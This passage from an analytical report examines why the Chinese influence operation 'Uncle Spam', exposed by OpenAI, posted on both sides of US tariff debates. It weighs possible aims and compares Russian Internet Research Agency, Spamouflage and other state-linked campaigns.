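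The same figures partly support the worry about cheaper output. The remaining 113,531 tweets got at least one like, and the most successful had 31,303 engagements. If success is mostly luck, an operation that can write ten times as many posts for the same money has ten times as many chances at a hit like that. It can also keep going for longer without one. DiResta does not treat failure as a reason to leave such networks alone, because they can build legitimacy over time.

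But luck is probably only part of the explanation. Posting more doesn't bring an account more real followers, and it gives platforms more to catch. Two of Sneer Review's Reddit posts were blocked or removed. Secondary Infektion spent years posting forgeries that nearly everyone ignored. Its breakthrough came with leaked trade documents that a politician wanted to use in an election campaign. As far as anyone has reported, Uncle Spam had no leaked material and offered only opinions about US politics, which Americans were already producing in large numbers.

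## Why one operation would argue both sides

OpenAI thought Uncle Spam's operators probably wanted to exploit existing political divisions rather than promote a position. It noted that the accounts often produced content for opposing sides in the same session, and that other influence operations were known to work this way. It quoted no prompt in which an operator explained the aim, so its explanation is an inference from the posts and from those other operations.

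On this reading, the operators would gain if Americans grew angrier with each other, whichever side won. The posts in favor of tariffs are the best evidence for this reading, because US tariffs hurt Chinese exporters. According to an infographic by Graphika, Chinese state influence actors were pushing messages intended to undermine US trade policy in February and March 2025. An operation with only that goal would have had no reason to post a tweet supporting tariffs, unless the tweet was a caricature, and OpenAI didn't describe it as one.

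So the operators were probably not just campaigning against tariffs. Several explanations remain possible, and OpenAI discussed only its own.

### Other explanations that fit the same posts

The operators may instead have been collecting followers for later use, trying out messages, or filling a quota. Nobody seems to have published a test of these explanations for Uncle Spam, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis, based on what OpenAI reported and what is known about other operations.

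| Possible aim | What the operators would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting divisions | Keep arguing both sides of disputes that already anger people | Long runs of posts for one side, or on subjects nobody is fighting about |
| Winning followers | Keep each persona on one side, then use its audience for China's own messages | Personas that contradict themselves |
| Trying out messages | Post comparable versions, record the response and drop the failures | No interest in the results |
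| Filling a quota | Write a set number of posts on whatever is easy | Effort spent on finding an audience |

Accounts run from abroad can win followers with partisan content. In November 2025 X began showing where accounts were based, and Fortune (2025) reported that some accounts supporting Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement appeared to be outside the United States. One of them, MAGA NATION, had more than 400,000 followers. X's head of product warned that the location data were "not 100%". Uncle Spam's questions about posting times and follower lists fit the aim of winning followers, and so do its contradictory tweets, if each persona stuck to one side.

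OpenAI reported no Uncle Spam account that built a partisan audience and then started posting about Taiwan, though it may have banned the accounts before any could. An operation that only wants established accounts can also buy them. In *#PuppetMaster*, Fulde-Hardy (2026) traced Facebook accounts used in some Spamouflage activity to a seller in Bangladesh.

The message-testing explanation is weaker. Chinese operators do test their messages, and a work report from one of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 recommended "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". But OpenAI did not mention any request from Uncle Spam to compare results. The results would also have been nearly useless, because most of the X posts got few or no likes. For example, 50 tweets for tariffs and 50 against might get four likes in total, three of them for the tweets in favor. If each like were equally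 likely to go to either side, a split at least that uneven would happen about 63% of the time.

A quota would explain why the operators kept posting when hardly anyone responded. Other Chinese operations left signs of routine office work. Sneer Review's performance review listed timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, starting with instructions to log into each account and check its activity. The users behind a later campaign often asked for a specific number of comments, each within a short character limit. OpenAI mentioned Uncle Spam's volume but no comparable paperwork.

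A quota doesn't explain why the operation argued both sides, though. A hundred tweets against tariffs would fill it as well as 50 on each side, and would be easier to justify to a Chinese client. The questions about posting times also suggest that someone cared how people responded, although a manager may have been counting likes as well as posts.

These aims can coexist. A manager might choose to aggravate an American dispute and then give the staff a daily target. That combination seems the most likely, because the wish to aggravate explains the choice of posts and the target explains why the staff kept posting. It is still possible that the operation was trying to build a following, and the complete posting history of a few personas would help to settle this. If those personas argued consistently for one side and later turned to Chinese causes, OpenAI's reading would look incomplete.

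### The Russian precedent

OpenAI didn't say which "known methodologies" it meant. The obvious precedent is Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose accounts took both sides in arguments about police shootings. Arif, Stewart and Starbird discovered this partly by accident and reported it in *Acting the Part* (2018).

Researchers had collected 58.8 million tweets containing words such as "gunman" and "shooting", posted between December 31, 2015 and October 5, 2016, and used them to study arguments about Black Lives Matter. In November 2017, Twitter released a list of 2,752 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the researchers recognized several. They mapped who had retweeted whom in the Black Lives Matter discussion, which split into two distinct communities. At least 29 of the listed accounts had a meaningful presence in the discussion, with different accounts active in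 each community, and users on both sides had retweeted them.

Arif and colleagues then read those accounts' tweets and profiles and concluded that the accounts imitated ordinary users to target different audiences, encourage antagonism and undermine trust in sources of information. This supports OpenAI's reading by showing that an earlier operation put separate personas on opposite sides of an American dispute. It is weaker evidence of how well the method works, because the researchers chose the 29 accounts for being well integrated into the discussion, and those accounts were only about 1% of Twitter's list.

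Russian accounts also argued both sides of the vaccine debate. In *Weaponized Health Communication*, Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2018) compared how often bots, trolls and average users tweeted about vaccines between July 2014 and September 2017, and analyzed messages under a hashtag associated with Russian trolls. According to a later review, *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, the trolls posted about vaccines more often than average users, and in equal numbers for and against.

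Posting equally on both sides makes a lopsided debate look more evenly divided. Suppose 90 of every 100 genuine tweets support vaccination. If trolls add 50 tweets on each side, the share in support drops to 140 out of 200, or 70%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Broniatowski and colleagues called this "false equivalency" and said it eroded public consensus. The tactic would have had less effect for Uncle Spam, because tariffs were already a partisan dispute with no similar consensus to erode.

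Even the Russian accounts probably had more than one purpose. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation Shared by Conservative and Liberal Russian Trolls on Twitter* found that personas on the left and right discussed subjects from vaccines to diet and weight loss. It interprets this variety as an attempt to polarize discussion, which is plausible for posts about abortion or Medicaid but less plausible for posts about dieting. Some of those posts may just have made the personas look normal or brought them followers.

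### Spamouflage's American voters

Researchers have documented Spamouflage's move into American partisan politics better than that of any other Chinese network. OpenAI has not said that Spamouflage and Uncle Spam are connected. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) attributes Spamouflage with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors. In 2020 the network often criticized the US political system but rarely mentioned elections. Before the 2022 midterms it attacked both parties, and from mid-2023 it relied more on personas posing as American voters.

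Graphika identified 15 such accounts on X and one on TikTok, plus an invented news outlet with accounts on several platforms. Some claimed to be peace or human rights advocates. At least five said they were American voters, soldiers or people who loved America but had become disappointed with its government. One profile read, "is the present America still our America?"

The accounts mostly criticized Biden, but a smaller number of posts criticized Trump and the Republicans. Graphika concluded that the operators wanted to disparage American politicians in general and make the country look like a declining power with weak leaders. This differs somewhat from both-sides posting, in which one operation takes opposed positions on the same issue under different personas. Calling Trump a fraud and Biden a coward, as one Spamouflage image did, can be a single argument about bad leadership, whereas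 supporting and opposing tariffs is a contradiction. Graphika's explanation would fit Uncle Spam's veteran personas, who criticized the administration, but not its posts in favor of tariffs.

Chinese propaganda officials had a reason to want American-sounding accounts even if they weren't trying to divide Americans. DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) describes guidance from the Central Propaganda Department to "localize" propaganda so that it resonates with its audience and spreads China's preferred narratives. An operator following that guidance might join American arguments to become believable before promoting China.

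Spamouflage's operators put some work into making their personas believable. One persona, an antiwar activist, blamed a three-week silence on a relapse of depression. But another, supposedly a journalism student with "no home in America", posted a Chinese phrase about a utility bill and later deleted it. An X community called "NO WAR" had 25 members, and 11 of them were among the 15 accounts Graphika had identified.

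Harlan Report, an invented news outlet, was the big exception to the lack of interest. One of its TikTok videos, which mocked Biden, got 1.5 million views. The operators presented the person behind its X account first as a veteran in New York, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida. They also deleted a cartoon from the account that attacked Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist and frequent Spamouflage target. Throughout these changes, the account supported Trump. Harlan Report is decent evidence that winning an audience can be an aim in itself, and that consistent partisanship helps. Graphika did not report that the operators later used that audience for pro-China messages.

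Graphika published a follow-up report, *The #Americans - Season 2*, on October 30, 2026, four days before the midterms. It had found accounts on X that questioned the integrity of elections and used much the same tactics as in 2024, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press story. Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were amplifying MAGA-style personas. Another account, which apparently replaced a removed one, attacked Democratic leaders during the October 2025 government shutdown and criticized immigration policy.

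Graphika also flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but posted pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika thought the original operator had sold the account or otherwise lost control of it, or that someone had hijacked it, but couldn't tell which. So although the account looks like the second stage of a plan to win followers first and post political content later, the people now using it probably didn't build its audience.

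Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and has tracked Spamouflage, told the Associated Press there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and said it had been more effective at harassing the Chinese diaspora. Graphika had seen an example of such harassment a few months earlier. Its *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (2026) describes doctored flyers that gave misleading information about a human rights group's event and about pro-Tibet and Uyghur protests. The flyers can be explained without assuming an aim to polarize Americans. Linvill doubts that the American personas work, but the operation may still have been trying to divide people.

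Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections". Liu offered no other explanation for the accounts in the statement the Associated Press quoted. On November 2, Cook (2026) argued in *How China Might Target US Midterms* that Chinese influence campaigns were not visible, but that Beijing could use the messaging app WeChat and the AI model DeepSeek. Cook's view is compatible with Graphika's findings if the accounts were as easy to overlook as Linvill implied.

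### When Chinese operations took one side

Sneer Review is the closest parallel to Uncle Spam in OpenAI's June 2025 report. It too posted on both sides of an American dispute, in this case over the closure of the US foreign aid agency. It used some of the comments supporting the closure to complain about tariffs, saying they had caused so much economic hardship that the closure was necessary.

On other subjects, Sneer Review took only one side. It wrote dozens of comments in Chinese against *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. It also spread a false claim that Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticized Chinese investments, had appeared in a pornographic film. The same operators therefore argued both sides about an American agency but only one side about China's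 critics. A quota alone does not easily explain this difference, which fits OpenAI's interpretation of Uncle Spam fairly well.

The two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report each took one side. Data Center Bandwagon posted comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centers were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills, alongside links to real news stories. OpenAI did not report any posts defending data centers. It linked the campaign's operators to a private company serving provincial governments. CyberScoop had earlier quoted a US intelligence official describing a similar arrangement, in which China worked with a technology company to create content that "connects with local audiences".

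The operators' work report from that campaign recommended building trustworthy personas with lifestyle and current-affairs posts, paying for Facebook ads and keeping backup accounts. These tactics are close to the plan to win followers, and they didn't require arguing both sides of an issue.

Tech and Tariffs is the better comparison because it covered Uncle Spam's main subject. Its comments and cartoons attacked US tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology. The campaign also wrote in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, and accused the US of betraying its allies. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. A tweet in favor of tariffs would have worked against that aim.

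OpenAI nevertheless explained these campaigns much as it explained Uncle Spam, as attempts to exploit real public concerns and encourage distrust. (OpenAI depends on data centers, so it wasn't a neutral observer of the first campaign.) If one-sided and two-sided campaigns both count as exploiting divisions, that description explains how operators choose their subjects better than it explains why they would contradict themselves.

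Posting on both sides doesn't seem to be the norm, even among the operations OpenAI has caught. Its June 2025 report covered six influence operations and described opposed posts on the same issue in only two, Sneer Review and Uncle Spam. High Five praised the Philippine president, Helgoland Bite supported a German far-right party, and STORM-2035 backed causes such as Scottish independence without arguing the reverse. VAGue Focus was mainly trying to collect intelligence. Adding the June 2026 campaigns makes it two out of eight. That isn't a representative sample, and it could be an undercount, because an investigator who finds only one side of a two-sided operation will think it is one-sided.

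Russian operators didn't always argue both sides. *Same Schmitz, Different Day*, by Ronzaud, Stubbs and Williams, reports that before the 2022 midterms, people linked to the Internet Research Agency's past activity aimed divisive cartoons at far-right American audiences and tried to undermine Democratic candidates in four states. They evidently thought they could inflame an argument by taking only one side.
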